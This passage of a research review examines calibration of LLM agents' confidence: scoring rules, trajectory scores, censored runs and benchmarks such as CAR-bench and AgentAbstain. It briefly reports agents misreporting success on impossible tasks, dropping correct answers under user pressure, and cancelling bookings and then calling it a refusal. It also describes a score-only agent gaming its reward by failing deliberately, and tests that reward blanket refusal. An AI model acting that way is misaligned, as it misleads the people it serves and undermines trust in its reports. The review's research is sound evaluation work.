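$$\text{InfoECE}=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\bigl|\text{acc}_b-\text{conf}_b\bigr|$$

This is the average size of the signed gap, so it has the same weakness of comparing only averages. It also uses the dialogue's final length, so it can be calculated only after the dialogue ends.

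The second measure, Kendall's τ, tests whether confidence rises. It takes every pair of turns in a dialogue of $L$ turns, subtracts the number of pairs in which confidence fell from the number in which it rose, and divides by the number of pairs:

$$\tau=\frac{N_{\text{rose}}-N_{\text{fell}}}{L(L-1)/2}$$

Confidences of 0.3, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.8 rise in five pairs and fall in one, so τ is 4/6, or 0.67.

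Zhang, Yang and colleagues also introduced P(Sufficient), a confidence score equal to the model's probability of saying yes when asked whether the clues so far show that the answer is the only possible one. The table gives results for the city game, where the models' answers were right less than a fifth of the time across all turns.

| Method | Llama-3.1-70B: InfoECE | Llama-3.1-70B: τ | Qwen2.5-72B: InfoECE | Qwen2.5-72B: τ |
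|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Agreement among 20 answers | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.13 |
| P(True) | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| P(Sufficient) | 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.28 | 0.84 |

P(Sufficient) did much better here, partly because its stricter question produces lower confidence scores, which are closer to the low accuracy in this game. On one of the quiz datasets, where Qwen2.5-72B was right about half the time, P(Sufficient) had an InfoECE of 0.33, no better than P(True) at 0.32.

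Confidence might also rise just because the conversation is longer. To check, Zhang, Yang and colleagues replaced the latest clue with a useless exchange in which the model asks whether the hint is valid and the user says yes. In the city game, Qwen2.5-72B's P(True) rose from 52% to 67% after the useless exchange and to 81% after a real clue. Llama-3.1-70B's P(Sufficient) fell from 14% to 3% after the useless exchange and rose to 28% after a real clue. Ideally it wouldn't have changed after the useless exchange, which added no evidence, though Zhang, Yang and colleagues count the fall in P(Sufficient)'s favour. Qwen2.5-72B's P(Sufficient) fell by 13 points even after a real clue.

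Requiring a rising trend is reasonable in these games because every clue is true and helpful, and the researchers kept only dialogues that ended in a correct answer. The requirement is wrong for a forecast of whether a whole task will succeed. As information arrives, a calibrated forecast of a fixed outcome should rise in runs that are going well and fall in the others, but its average over all runs should stay the same.

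Customers can also mislead an agent. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, asked models factual questions and then tried to talk them out of their answers. They computed ECE separately for each turn, much as Lin and colleagues do for each step. With Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA and confidence based on token probabilities, ECE rose from 0.06 on the first turn to 0.26 on the second, while ECE pooled over all turns was only 0.09. Across three datasets, the model had replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in 23.7% of the conversations where confidence rose.

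A small network trained on the model's internal representations cut the second-turn error to 0.02, but it requires access to those representations. An airline agent is under similar pressure when a customer insists that a forbidden change is allowed, so it would make sense to measure calibration separately after turns in which the customer objects.

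## Scoring rules for a running forecast, and trajectories cut short

Calibration error is meaningful only for a group of forecasts, whereas a scoring rule such as the Brier score grades each forecast separately. The rule turns a stated probability and an outcome into a number, and an evaluator can add up these numbers over a run. Under a suitable rule, an agent gets the best average total by reporting its actual probability of success at every step.

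### What the forecast should track

The right forecast at step $t$ is $V_t$, the probability of eventual success given everything seen so far. It can rise or fall at the next step, but the average of $V_{t+1}$ over everything that could happen next equals $V_t$. An agent that expects to be more confident after its next look-up, whatever the record shows, should therefore raise its forecast now.

### Why honest reporting gives the best expected score

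Let $S(p,y)$ be the score for forecasting $p$ when the outcome is $y$, with higher scores better. The rule is strictly proper if, whenever the true probability of success is $V$,

$$\mathbb{E}[S(V,Y)]>\mathbb{E}[S(p,Y)]\quad\text{for every } p\neq V.$$

The log score gives $\log p$ for a success and $\log(1-p)$ for a failure. A perfect score is 0, and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The expected score is $V\log p+(1-V)\log(1-p)$. Its slope in $p$ is $V/p-(1-V)/(1-p)$, which is zero only at $p=V$. If the true chance is 0.7, the expected score is −0.61 for a report of 0.7, −0.69 for 0.5, and −0.76 for 0.9.

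Some natural-looking rules fail this test. Absolute error rewards exaggeration: an agent with a true chance of 0.7 expects an error of 0.42 if it reports 0.7, but only 0.30 if it reports 1. The zero–one score checks only whether the forecast was on the right side of 0.5. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) notes that this score is proper but not strictly proper. An honest forecast gets the best expected score, but forecasts of 0.51 and 0.99 earn the same score.

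Hathidara trained a shopping agent's stated confidence with six different rewards, including absolute error. All six gave an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.88, with overlapping intervals, so the choice of rule seemed not to matter by this measure. This doesn't show that absolute error is harmless, because exaggerating confidence without changing the ranking leaves AUROC the same.

### The Trajectory Proper Score

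Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, extend this idea to a whole run. Their Trajectory Proper Score compares the forecast $F_t$ at every step with the final outcome and takes a weighted sum:

$$\mathrm{TPS}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}w_t\,S(F_t,Y),\qquad w_t=\frac{2(T-t+1)}{T(T+1)}.$$

These default weights favour early steps and add up to 1. For a four-step run they are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

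Honest forecasting is optimal overall because it is optimal at each step. Given the history at step $t$, the task will succeed with probability $V_t$, so any other forecast has a lower expected score at that step. The total shortfall is the sum of these shortfalls, each multiplied by a positive weight, so it is zero only if $F_t=V_t$ at every step. The proof doesn't assume that the steps are independent, so it holds even though they all share one outcome.

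This is a small mathematical extension of a known result. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) reviews a theorem that a scoring rule is strictly proper if and only if the best forecast, given any information, is the true conditional probability.

Suppose a four-step run fails. One agent loses confidence as it goes, while another becomes more confident. The table shows each forecast's contribution to the log score.

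| Step | Weight | First agent's forecast | Contribution | Second agent's forecast | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.70 | −0.48 | 0.90 | −0.92 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.50 | −0.21 | 0.90 | −0.69 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.30 | −0.07 | 0.95 | −0.60 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.10 | −0.01 | 0.95 | −0.30 |
| Total | 1.0 | | −0.77 | | −2.51 |

The first agent scores much better than the second, but an agent that always forecast 0.5 would have scored −0.69, better than either. One run can't show which forecaster is better, because the guarantee holds only on average.

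If the second agent had ended with a forecast of 1.00, its score would have been minus infinity. Raghu and colleagues avoid this by replacing 1 with 0.999999. The last step would then have lowered the score by 1.38 instead of 0.30, despite having the smallest weight.

The guarantee also assumes that the score doesn't influence how the agent behaves. An agent trained only to maximise the score could fail every task on purpose, forecast 0 each time and get a perfect score. Raghu and colleagues therefore recommend using the score to train a confidence estimator while the agent's behaviour stays fixed. Hathidara trained a live agent with a reward that also depended on whether the task succeeded.

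### What other measures overlook

AUROC depends only on how forecasts are ranked, not on their probability values, and binned calibration error is zero for a forecaster that always gives the base rate. With limited data, that uninformative forecast can get a lower calibration error than an informative one, which will show some error by chance.

Raghu and colleagues identify a further problem with reducing the series to one number before scoring it, such as the last, mean or minimum confidence that Zhang and colleagues used for Trajectory ECE. Suppose the true chance of success is 0.5 at step 1, then rises to 0.7 or falls to 0.3 at step 2 with equal probability. The next table compares honest forecasts with ones designed to exploit each summary under the Brier score.

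| Summary | Honest forecasts give | Dishonest forecasts | They give | Average Brier gain from dishonesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.6 or 0.4 | 0.5, then 0.9 or 0.1 | 0.7 or 0.3 | 0.01 |
| Minimum | 0.5 or 0.3 | 1.0, then 0.7 or 0.3 | 0.7 or 0.3 | 0.02 |
| Last | 0.7 or 0.3 | Anything, then 0.7 or 0.3 | 0.7 or 0.3 | 0 |

Scoring the mean of an agent's forecasts penalises honest reporting, because the mean includes earlier forecasts made with less information. Scoring only the last forecast avoids this penalty, but the agent can then report anything in its earlier forecasts without affecting its score. These objections apply only if each number is a forecast of whether the whole task will succeed. If each number is the agent's confidence in its current action, taking the minimum may be a reasonable way to look for a step that is likely to fail.

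### Recalibrating confidence on τ²-bench

To test how much these differences matter in practice, Raghu and colleagues ran Gemma 4 31B on τ²-bench and analysed 201 graded runs, of which 44.3% succeeded. The agent's stated confidences clustered around 0.90, 0.95 and 1.00. The researchers then recalibrated them with Platt scaling, fitting the curve on one half of the runs and applying it to the other. A stated 0.90 became about 0.33, 0.95 became 0.34 and 1.00 became 0.47.

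| Forecast | AUROC | Trajectory ECE | Weighted Brier score | Weighted log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.623 | 0.537 | 0.543 | −6.351 |
| Recalibrated confidence | 0.611 | 0.082 | 0.243 | −0.679 |
| Always 44.3% | 0.500 | 0.000 | 0.247 | −0.687 |

Recalibration improved the log score by 5.67 nats (about 43 standard errors) but changed AUROC by only about 0.01, and that change occurred only because the two halves had slightly different curves. The recalibrated forecast's log score was only 0.008 nats better than the constant forecast's, and the constant forecast had the best trajectory ECE.

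Most of the 5.67-nat improvement comes from claims of complete certainty. On a failed run, a forecast of 1.00 scores −13.8 nats, compared with −3.0 for a forecast of 0.95. An average of −6.35 implies that roughly three-quarters of the weight in failed runs fell on steps where the agent said it was certain. Capping forecasts at 0.99 would have reduced the improvement to less than 2 nats, so the size of the log-score gain depends heavily on an arbitrary cap. On the Brier score, which needs no cap, the stated confidences were also far worse than a constant forecast, and the recalibrated ones were barely better than it.

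The agent's numbers were therefore on the wrong scale and contained little information about which runs would succeed. A simple recalibration curve could correct only the scale. *AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on training agents to forecast events, draws a related distinction between an information gap, where the agent hasn't gathered relevant evidence, and a reporting gap, where its forecast differs from the best one possible given the evidence it has. Recalibration can close only part of the reporting gap. The τ²-bench result doesn't show whether the agent ignored warning signs in the conversations or whether failure was hard to foresee.

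Some of the apparent overconfidence may also come from unclear instructions. The τ²-bench agent's instructions asked for a "confidence" without specifying whether it meant confidence in the current action or in the whole task. An agent that was 95% sure that a look-up was correct could therefore look very overconfident about the task. On HotpotQA, the instructions did ask for the probability of eventual success, but the pattern was similar. Recalibration raised the log score from −2.642 to −0.677, while a constant forecast scored −0.679.

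### Runs stopped by a step limit

Of the τ²-bench runs, 201 received a grade and another 77 ended without one, mostly because of tool errors. Evaluators often drop ungraded runs, but that can remove many of the hardest tasks.

How to score an unfinished run depends on what the agent was supposed to forecast. If it was forecasting success within the step limit, a run that hits the limit has failed, so the outcome is known. Lin and colleagues took this approach with 12 HotpotQA runs that never produced an answer. If the agent was forecasting whether it would eventually succeed, the outcome is unknown, and statisticians call the run censored.

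Raghu and colleagues make two assumptions to score censored runs. First, for a given task, the stopping point does not depend on when the outcome would have been settled. Second, given the run's history, knowing that it stopped does not help predict whether it would have succeeded. A step limit fixed in advance plausibly meets both conditions.

A monitor that stops runs because they are going badly violates the first assumption. *StopLoss* (2026) describes one, a small language model that checks a run every three steps and aborts it if the predicted risk of failure is too high. Lin and colleagues advise switching off any such control during evaluation, or correcting for the runs it removes.

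Under the two assumptions, the exact score for a forecast in a run stopped after step $Z$ averages over the two possible outcomes:

$$V_Z\,S(F_t,1)+(1-V_Z)\,S(F_t,0).$$

This keeps honest reporting optimal for the steps that took place, but it requires estimating $V_Z$, the chance that the agent would have succeeded if it had continued, using rollouts or a separate prediction model. A simpler option is to set $V_Z=0$ and score the run as a failure, but then the agent's best forecast becomes the probability of succeeding within the limit.

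#### WebShop

Raghu and colleagues applied the shortcut to 500 runs on WebShop, a simulated shopping site, with a limit of 30 steps. They excluded 192 runs that ended because the agent produced malformed output, which probably signals trouble with the task. Of the remaining 308 runs, 163 finished, taking 9.9 steps on average, and 145 (47%) hit the limit. The agent's average confidence was almost the same in both groups.

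| Forecast | Log score, 163 finished runs | Log score, all 308 runs | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalibrated stated confidence | −0.816 | −0.657 | +0.159 |
| Constant forecast | −0.828 | −0.666 | +0.162 |

Including the unfinished runs improved the score by 0.159 nats (95% interval 0.133 to 0.188). But the constant forecast's score improved by slightly more, so the improvement is not evidence that the agent's confidence estimates are good.

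The scores imply that the constant forecast was about 38%, the share of successes among all 308 runs. About 72% of the finished runs succeeded, so a 38% forecast does poorly on them and better once the 145 assumed failures are added. A constant forecast of 72% would have scored about −0.59 on the finished runs, better than either score for all 308. Whether adding the assumed failures improves or worsens the score therefore depends on which runs the evaluator used to set the forecast.

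The agent's stated confidence scored better than the constant forecast by 0.012 nats on the finished runs and by 0.009 on all 308. With weights that halve at each step, it scored better by 0.008 on the finished runs but worse by 0.003 on all 308. These margins are tiny, but they show that dropping unfinished runs can change which forecast scores better.

Excluding the malformed runs makes sense under the two assumptions, but it removes 38% of all attempts. An operator would usually count those runs as failures and want a warning beforehand.

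#### Are unfinished runs really failures?

Raghu and colleagues tested the shortcut directly on HotpotQA by taking 100 runs that had hit a seven-step limit and continuing each one up to ten times. In the 87 runs with at least five usable continuations, the agent succeeded 24% of the time on average (95% interval 15% to 33%). About 68% of the runs never succeeded, but 23% succeeded in more than half of their continuations. The next table compares the shortcut with scores that use these success rates.

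| Forecast | Log score, counted as failures | Log score, using continuations |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | −1.925 | −1.287 |
| Recalibrated stated confidence | −0.469 | −0.574 |
| Recalibrated token entropy | −0.437 | −0.598 |
| Constant forecast | −0.596 | −0.645 |

The shortcut penalized high forecasts too much and low ones too little. It also ranked token entropy above recalibrated stated confidence, while scoring with the continuations reversed that order. The two methods' scores are close and the sample is small, so the reversal may not be reliable. Still, treating these runs as near-certain failures was clearly wrong for about a quarter of them.

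The error may be smaller on WebShop, where unfinished runs had already lasted about three times as long as finished ones, but the researchers didn't continue those runs to check. An evaluator who wants to use the shortcut for eventual success should first continue a random sample of unfinished runs.

### Choosing the weights

Any fixed set of positive weights makes honest reporting optimal, but real forecasters are imperfect, and the weights affect which of them scores higher. Waghmare and Ziegel note that different proper scoring rules can likewise rank imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data.

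Front-loaded weights suit an operator who needs early warnings. In a 30-step run, the default weights give the first step 30 times as much influence as the last, and the first half of the run accounts for 74% of the total weight. On the web-research tasks that Li and colleagues studied, confidence was informative mainly at the final step, so these weights would give the agent little credit for what it learned during the run.

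Basing the weights on each run's actual length creates a more serious problem. Suppose a task has a 50% chance of success, successful runs take three steps and failed runs take nine. Step 1 then has a weight of 0.5 in successes and 0.2 in failures, so the forecast with the best expected score is $0.25/(0.25+0.10)\approx0.71$ instead of the true probability of 0.5. Raghu and colleagues state their proof for a fixed run length, so it doesn't cover this case. But they set the weights according to each run's length, so their scores may slightly favour overly optimistic forecasts wherever failures take longer.

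The solution is to use weights that depend only on what has happened by the time of the forecast. Lin and colleagues' checkpoint Brier score meets this condition by giving every checkpoint the same weight. An evaluator could also give extra weight to forecasts made just before a booking change, when a warning is most useful.

Another option is to report a score for each step instead of combining them. *Evaluating real-time probabilistic forecasts with application to National Basketball Association outcome prediction* (Yeh, Rice and Dubin, 2020) compares ESPN's live win probabilities with simpler forecasts by plotting the difference in Brier score throughout the game. ESPN's forecasts were well calibrated, but they weren't significantly better than those from a model that used only the score difference and the teams' relative strength. For agents, the plot should use step numbers, not the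 fraction of the run completed.

The scoring rule can also penalise some errors more than others. Raghu and colleagues use a two-parameter family of rules and suggest that making the first parameter smaller than the second, as in Beta(2,4), can emphasise overconfidence. At the extremes, however, their formula penalises overconfidence less. The penalty is 1/60 for being certain of success and failing, but 1/30 for being certain of failure and succeeding. An operator mainly worried about false certainty of success should swap the two parameters.

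### Outcomes that aren't simply pass or fail

The Trajectory Proper Score requires a binary outcome, which suits τ²-bench but not every task. *WebShop* (2022) defines a reward from 0 to 1 based on how well the purchase matches the requested product, options and price. In the version that *TurnOPD* (2026) describes, the agent receives this reward only after clicking "Buy Now". If only a perfect purchase counts as success, buying the right shirt in the wrong colour counts the same as buying an unrelated product.

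An evaluator could instead ask for the probability that the reward will exceed each of several cut-offs, and score each answer separately. The continuous ranked probability score, which Waghmare and Ziegel describe, extends this to every cut-off. If $G(x)$ is the forecast probability that the reward will be at most $x$, and $y$ is the actual reward, the score is

$$\mathrm{CRPS}=\int_0^1\bigl(G(x)-\mathbf{1}\{y\le x\}\bigr)^2\,dx,$$

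where lower is better and $\mathbf{1}\{y\le x\}$ is 1 if the reward is at most $x$ and 0 otherwise. This is the Brier score added up over all cut-offs, and it is strictly proper. An evaluator could apply it at each step, but the agent would have to forecast a whole distribution instead of a single probability.

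## Testing whether agents ask, verify or decline when they should be unsure

An agent can give a booking change a 20% chance of being right and still submit it. A scoring rule measures only the forecast, so if the change fails, the agent scores well despite having submitted it. In another kind of test, designers introduce a known reason for doubt, such as a missing tool or an ambiguous request, and record whether the agent asks, checks or declines.

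### An in-car assistant with planted doubts

*CAR-bench* (Kirmayr, Stappen and André, 2026) is such a test for a voice assistant in cars. A language model plays the driver. Of the agent's 58 tools, 29 fetch information, 27 change something (such as the route, the windows or an email), and two do neither, one of which lets the agent write down a plan. The agent must also follow 19 policies, such as checking the weather before opening the sunroof.

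The researchers wrote 100 ordinary tasks, each with one correct final state. They then made two kinds of altered task:

- **Impossible tasks (90).** The researchers remove a tool, a parameter of a tool or a tool's result. If the route search returns "unknown" for Paris, the agent should admit that it can't find a route.
- **Ambiguous tasks (50).** The researchers leave out a detail, such as which of several routes to Paris the driver wants. In some tasks only the driver can supply it. In others, the driver's stored preferences contain the answer, and the agent should look there before asking.

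On an ambiguous task, the agent fails if it guesses wrongly or asks the driver something it could have looked up. It also fails if it breaks a policy, makes an invalid call or skips a required look-up. A wrong change counts as a failure even if the agent later corrects it, because an unexpected change, such as a window opening, could distract the driver. An impossible task has no correct final state, so the grade depends mainly on whether the agent admits the limitation. The simulated driver, which knows what the researchers removed, makes this judgment and signals it with a hidden control word.

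Each agent attempts each task three times. The table gives the percentage of tasks the agent solved in all three attempts and, for the altered tasks, also the percentage it solved in at least one.

| Model | Ordinary, all three | Impossible, all three | Impossible, at least one | Ambiguous, all three | Ambiguous, at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80 | 48 | 71 | 46 | 68 |
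| GPT-5 | 66 | 60 | 82 | 36 | 68 |
| GPT-5.2 | 61 | 57 | 81 | 42 | 70 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 67 | 52 | 74 | 38 | 66 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 63 | 46 | 71 | 32 | 62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 59 | 41 | 75 | 22 | 52 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53 | 34 | 71 | 28 | 50 |
| GPT-4.1 | 57 | 31 | 45 | 22 | 46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, without reasoning | 48 | 32 | 52 | 22 | 34 |
| Qwen3-32B | 45 | 27 | 62 | 22 | 50 |
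| gpt-oss-120b | 36 | 37 | 60 | 12 | 28 |
| xLAM-2-32B | 26 | 11 | 32 | 12 | 16 |

No model consistently solved even half of the ambiguous tasks. GPT-5 responded correctly at least once on 68% of them but every time on only 36%, so it often failed on tasks it was able to solve. Performance on ordinary tasks also poorly predicts how well a model recognises impossible ones. Claude Opus 4.6 beat GPT-5 by 14 points on ordinary tasks but trailed it by 12 on impossible ones.

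Small differences in score mean little here, because each ambiguous task is worth two percentage points. Mistakes by the simulated driver can also lower scores. When Kirmayr and colleagues reviewed GPT-5's failures over five attempts, they found four ambiguous tasks that the model would have solved every time if the driver had behaved correctly. Newer models probably do better overall.

The researchers analysed failures on ambiguous tasks and found that about 90% of GPT-5's errors were premature, because it guessed or asked the driver before looking up what it needed. On impossible tasks, GPT-4.1 often reported success for an action it couldn't perform (about 40% of the errors). GPT-5 more often failed to mention a secondary check it couldn't carry out, such as the weather check (about 70%).

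### What behaviour leaves out

CAR-bench doesn't collect probabilities from agents, so its results can't be used to compute ECE, a Brier score or AUROC. An agent that guesses the route scores zero whether it was 95% sure, which would be a calibration problem, or 40% sure, which would mean its confidence was reasonable but its rule for acting was too loose. Lin and colleagues describe robots that continue despite doubt, and note that the model may produce a useful uncertainty signal that the robot's decision rule doesn't use.

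A pass is just as hard to interpret, because an agent that asks the right question could have been 50% or 85% sure of the answer, or could have been following an instruction to ask. Some researchers still call such behaviour "calibrated". For example, *Ask or Assume?* (2026) credits a system of coding agents with well-calibrated uncertainty because it asked little on simple tasks and more on complex ones. That pattern is sensible, but it doesn't show whether the system's confidence matched how often it was right.

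Behavioural tests can also reward indiscriminate caution. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2026) addresses this with 263 pairs of tasks. Each pair contains a task that the agent should carry out and a near-copy, changed in one planted detail, that it should decline or query. The agent gets credit only if it handles both correctly, so always acting and always refusing both score 0%, and choosing at random whether to act can't score above 25%. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%, and 13 scored below 50%.

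Their grader also checks the tool calls. Some agents cancelled a customer's flight, found no suitable replacement and then explained that they couldn't complete the rebooking. A grader that read only the final message could wrongly score this as a proper refusal.

Scores that require several decisions to all be correct are low partly because the chance of at least one error grows with the number of decisions. In *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026), a test of reasoning about people's preferences, GPT-6 Astra chose correctly between acting and intervening 92.6% of the time but got all six decisions right in only 65% of matched groups. If errors were independent, a model with that accuracy would get all six right about 63% of the time ($0.926^6$), which is close to the observed 65%.

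A planted-doubt test could show much more about an agent's confidence if the agent reported a number before it acted. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) has the agent report two numbers at every step, one for how much the request leaves open and one for how confident it is in its action. An evaluator could compare the first number between an ordinary task and its ambiguous copy. If the number is higher for the ambiguous copy but the agent still guesses, the agent noticed the gap and failed to act on it, whereas an unchanged number means it didn't notice.

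### Tools that raise or lower confidence

Looking something up when unsure can make an agent more confident without making its answer correct. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Confidence Dichotomy* with a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, in three set-ups: answering from memory, using a tool because it was instructed to, and using a tool after reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. The tool was a search engine for factual questions and a Python interpreter for mathematics.

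To compare the three set-ups on the same questions, they averaged the confidence the model stated on questions that all three got wrong. A lower average is better.

| Questions | Tool | From memory | Tool, by instruction | Tool, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
| HotpotQA | Search | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 |
| AIME 2024 | Interpreter | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 |
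| AIME 2025 | Interpreter | 0.968 | 0.904 | 0.879 |
| MATH-500 | Interpreter | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 |

Search raised the model's confidence in its wrong answers, and the interpreter lowered it. The differences between the first and last set-ups were statistically significant. Xuan and colleagues suggest this is because the tools give different feedback. A faulty program often produces an error message, whereas a search usually returns something whether or not it answers the question. The act of searching may also make the model more confident.

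The contrast is weaker than the labels "evidence tool" and "verification tool" suggest, because the type of question changed along with the tool and the experiment can't fully separate their effects. The model was already at 0.97 on mathematics, which left little room for a rise. An agent that gives its wrong answers 0.87 confidence is still badly overconfident, and the trained interpreter agent had an ECE of about 0.69 on the two AIME competitions. Larger deployed models may behave differently from a 3-billion-parameter one.

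Most customer-service tools are closer to search, since a look-up returns a record even if it's the wrong one. The booking software in τ-bench may be even more misleading, because it looks like a verification tool but accepts forbidden changes. An agent that assumes an accepted change was allowed will become more confident in its mistake.

#### Training agents to state honest confidence

Xuan and colleagues' remedy is a training reward that depends on both the answer and the stated confidence $q$:

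$$R=\begin{cases}1+\beta_1\bigl(1-(1-q)^2\bigr) & \text{if the answer is right}\\[2pt] -\beta_2\,q^2 & \text{if it is wrong.}\end{cases}$$

A right answer scores at least 1 and a wrong one at most 0. If $\beta_1=\beta_2=\beta$, an agent with a true chance $p$ of being right does best by stating $q=p$. If the two values differ, the best $q$ is above or below $p$.

The gap in reward between right and wrong answers matters because a simpler reward, 1 for a right answer minus the Brier penalty, gives the agent little reason to try. An agent that honestly reports its chance $p$ of being right expects $p^2$ under the simpler reward and $p+\beta p^2$ under the new one. Raising $p$ from 0 to 0.2 adds 0.04 to the expected reward under the simpler reward, but at least 0.2 under the new one.

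The experiments fit this calculation. On Natural Questions, the simpler reward cut ECE from 0.528 to 0.091, but accuracy fell from 43.1% to 22.3%. The new reward gave an ECE of 0.303 and raised AUROC from 0.600 to 0.699, with accuracy at 45.5%. Its Brier score was also 0.303, worse than the 0.248 that a constant forecast of 45.5% would get. On SimpleQA-verified, which the researchers didn't use in training, the new reward beat a constant forecast (0.191 against 0.232). The method reduced the agent's severe overconfidence, but not always enough to make its confidence useful.

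### Asking about the blanks in a tool call

When the user has the missing information, the agent must decide which question to ask. *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents* (Suri, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) bases that decision on the parameters of the tool call the agent is about to make.

Their agent lists candidate calls and gives each parameter a certainty: 1 if the request specifies it, $1/n$ if it could take any of $n$ values, and a tiny number if the possibilities are unlimited. The product of these is the candidate's certainty, $\pi_c$. A question divides the candidates into groups $C_1,\dots,C_M$, one for each possible answer, and its value is

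$$\mathrm{EVPI}(q)=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\max_{c\in C_m}\pi_c-\max_{c}\pi_c.$$

EVPI stands for "expected value of perfect information". Here it's the expected increase in the chance of picking the call that the user wants.

Suppose a customer could mean any of three flights and either of two payment cards. That gives six candidate calls, each with a certainty of 1/6. Asking about the flight raises the chance of picking the right call to 1/2, a gain of 1/3. Asking about the card raises it only to 1/3, a gain of 1/6, so the agent should ask about the flight first. In the experiments, the agent subtracted 0.5 from a question's score for every earlier question about the same parameter. It stopped asking when the best remaining score fell below a tenth of the leading candidate's certainty.

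Suri and colleagues tested the method on ClarifyBench, which they built partly from BFCL tasks by removing details from requests or making them infeasible. With GPT-4o on ambiguous requests, the agent got 59.7% of tool calls completely right and asked 1.39 questions per task. The best competing method got 55.7% right and asked 2.56. On requests with nothing missing, the new agent still asked an average of 1.08 questions.

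The same certainties can guide training. Suri and colleagues made the reward for a tool call larger when certainty was high and the reward for a question larger when certainty was low. They tested this on When2Call, which measures how well a model chooses between calling a tool, asking and declining. A 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 36.5% to 65.2%, while a 7-billion-parameter model trained with an ordinary reward reached 45.1%. These figures are the best of three training runs.

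These certainties measure how completely the request specifies the call, not how likely the call is to be right. In the earlier rebooking example, the customer had chosen the flight and the payment method, so even a forbidden change would have had a certainty of 1. The method also treats the possible values of a parameter as equally likely and doesn't compare its certainties with outcomes, so they may not be calibrated. It seems best suited to deciding what to ask, with a separate check on whether the action is allowed.

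### Why a calibrated risk does not settle what to do

Suppose an agent's confidence is perfectly calibrated and it reports 0.8. Whether it should go ahead still depends on what a failure would cost and whether stopping would help. Lin and colleagues define the gain from an intervention $i$, such as asking or handing over to a person, as

$$A_i(h_t)=\mathbb{E}[U\mid \text{do } i,\ h_t]-\mathbb{E}[U\mid \text{continue},\ h_t],$$

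where $U$ is the value of the final result and $h_t$ is the history so far. If $U$ leaves out the cost of the intervention itself, the agent should intervene when the gain exceeds that cost.

Let $r$ be the risk of failure, $L$ the loss in dollars if the agent fails, $e$ the share of failures that an intervention, such as asking a question, would prevent, and $k$ the dollar cost of the time and annoyance it causes. If the intervention does no other harm, its net gain is $reL-k$. In each row of this invented example, the risk is 0.2 and a question costs 1 dollar.

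| Situation | Loss from a failure (dollars) | Failures prevented | Net gain (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask "Is this the right order?" before looking it up | 0.10 | All | −0.98 |
| Ask the same question before sending an irreversible refund | 200 | All | +39 |
| Ask it after sending the refund | 200 | None | −1 |
| Ask the customer whether the policy allows the refund | 200 | None | −1 |

The agent can easily redo a wrong look-up, so asking first wouldn't be worthwhile even if failure were certain. For the refund, asking is worthwhile whenever the risk of failure exceeds 0.5%, so the agent should ask even at a confidence of 0.99. The last row is based on the assumption that the customer doesn't know the policy, so the agent should read it or consult a colleague instead of asking the customer.

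In simpler settings, a threshold on risk is enough. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores $-\lambda$ and declining scores 0, the agent should answer when its chance of being right exceeds $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, which is 0.8 for $\lambda=4$. *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents* (2026) uses this kind of rule, known as Chow's rule, to decide whether to withhold a finished answer. It has no such formula for stopping a run early, because acting on an early estimate can also end a run that would have produced a good answer, so the researchers had to set those triggers by experiment.

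Lin and colleagues point out that intervening whenever the risk passes a threshold is optimal only if the gain from intervening rises with the risk. Along a trajectory, it often doesn't. In the rebooking run, the risk of failure was highest after the agent had submitted the change, when a warning could no longer help. Similarly, the operator should hand over the cases that staff would handle better than the agent by enough to justify the cost, and these aren't always the ones the agent is least sure of.

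Intervening too often can also lower performance. In *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026), a controller that intervened at 93% of opportunities lowered the agent's overall score by 0.071. When a rule limited the controller to 23% of opportunities, it raised the score by 0.034. Across nine decision rules, more frequent intervention was associated with worse performance (a correlation of −0.77), although this doesn't prove frequency was the cause.

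Dialogue researchers have long weighed the benefits of asking a question against the drawbacks. *Conversation as Action Under Uncertainty* (2013) describes this approach for an automated receptionist. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) apply it to language-model agents in four settings, including flight booking and medical diagnosis. Their agent matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives without task-specific tuning, which supports comparing benefits and drawbacks explicitly instead of using a fixed threshold.

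An evaluator can also measure the gain from an intervention directly by running the agent with and without it. *EviCast* (2026) does this for retrieval by having a model answer each question with and without the evidence and taking the difference in score as the gain. For a customer-service agent, the evaluator would compare rollouts that continue from the same point with and without the intervention.

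### Calibrated confidence and the next search

*Evaluating Confidence-Gated Retrieval with Matched Trajectory Replay* (Chhikara, 2026) tests what happens when a decision rule receives better-calibrated confidence scores and nothing else changes. Three models answered 1,852 questions from HotpotQA and 605 from the harder MuSiQue, both of which require combining several facts. Each model gave an answer and a confidence score before seeing any evidence and again after each of three fixed batches of passages.

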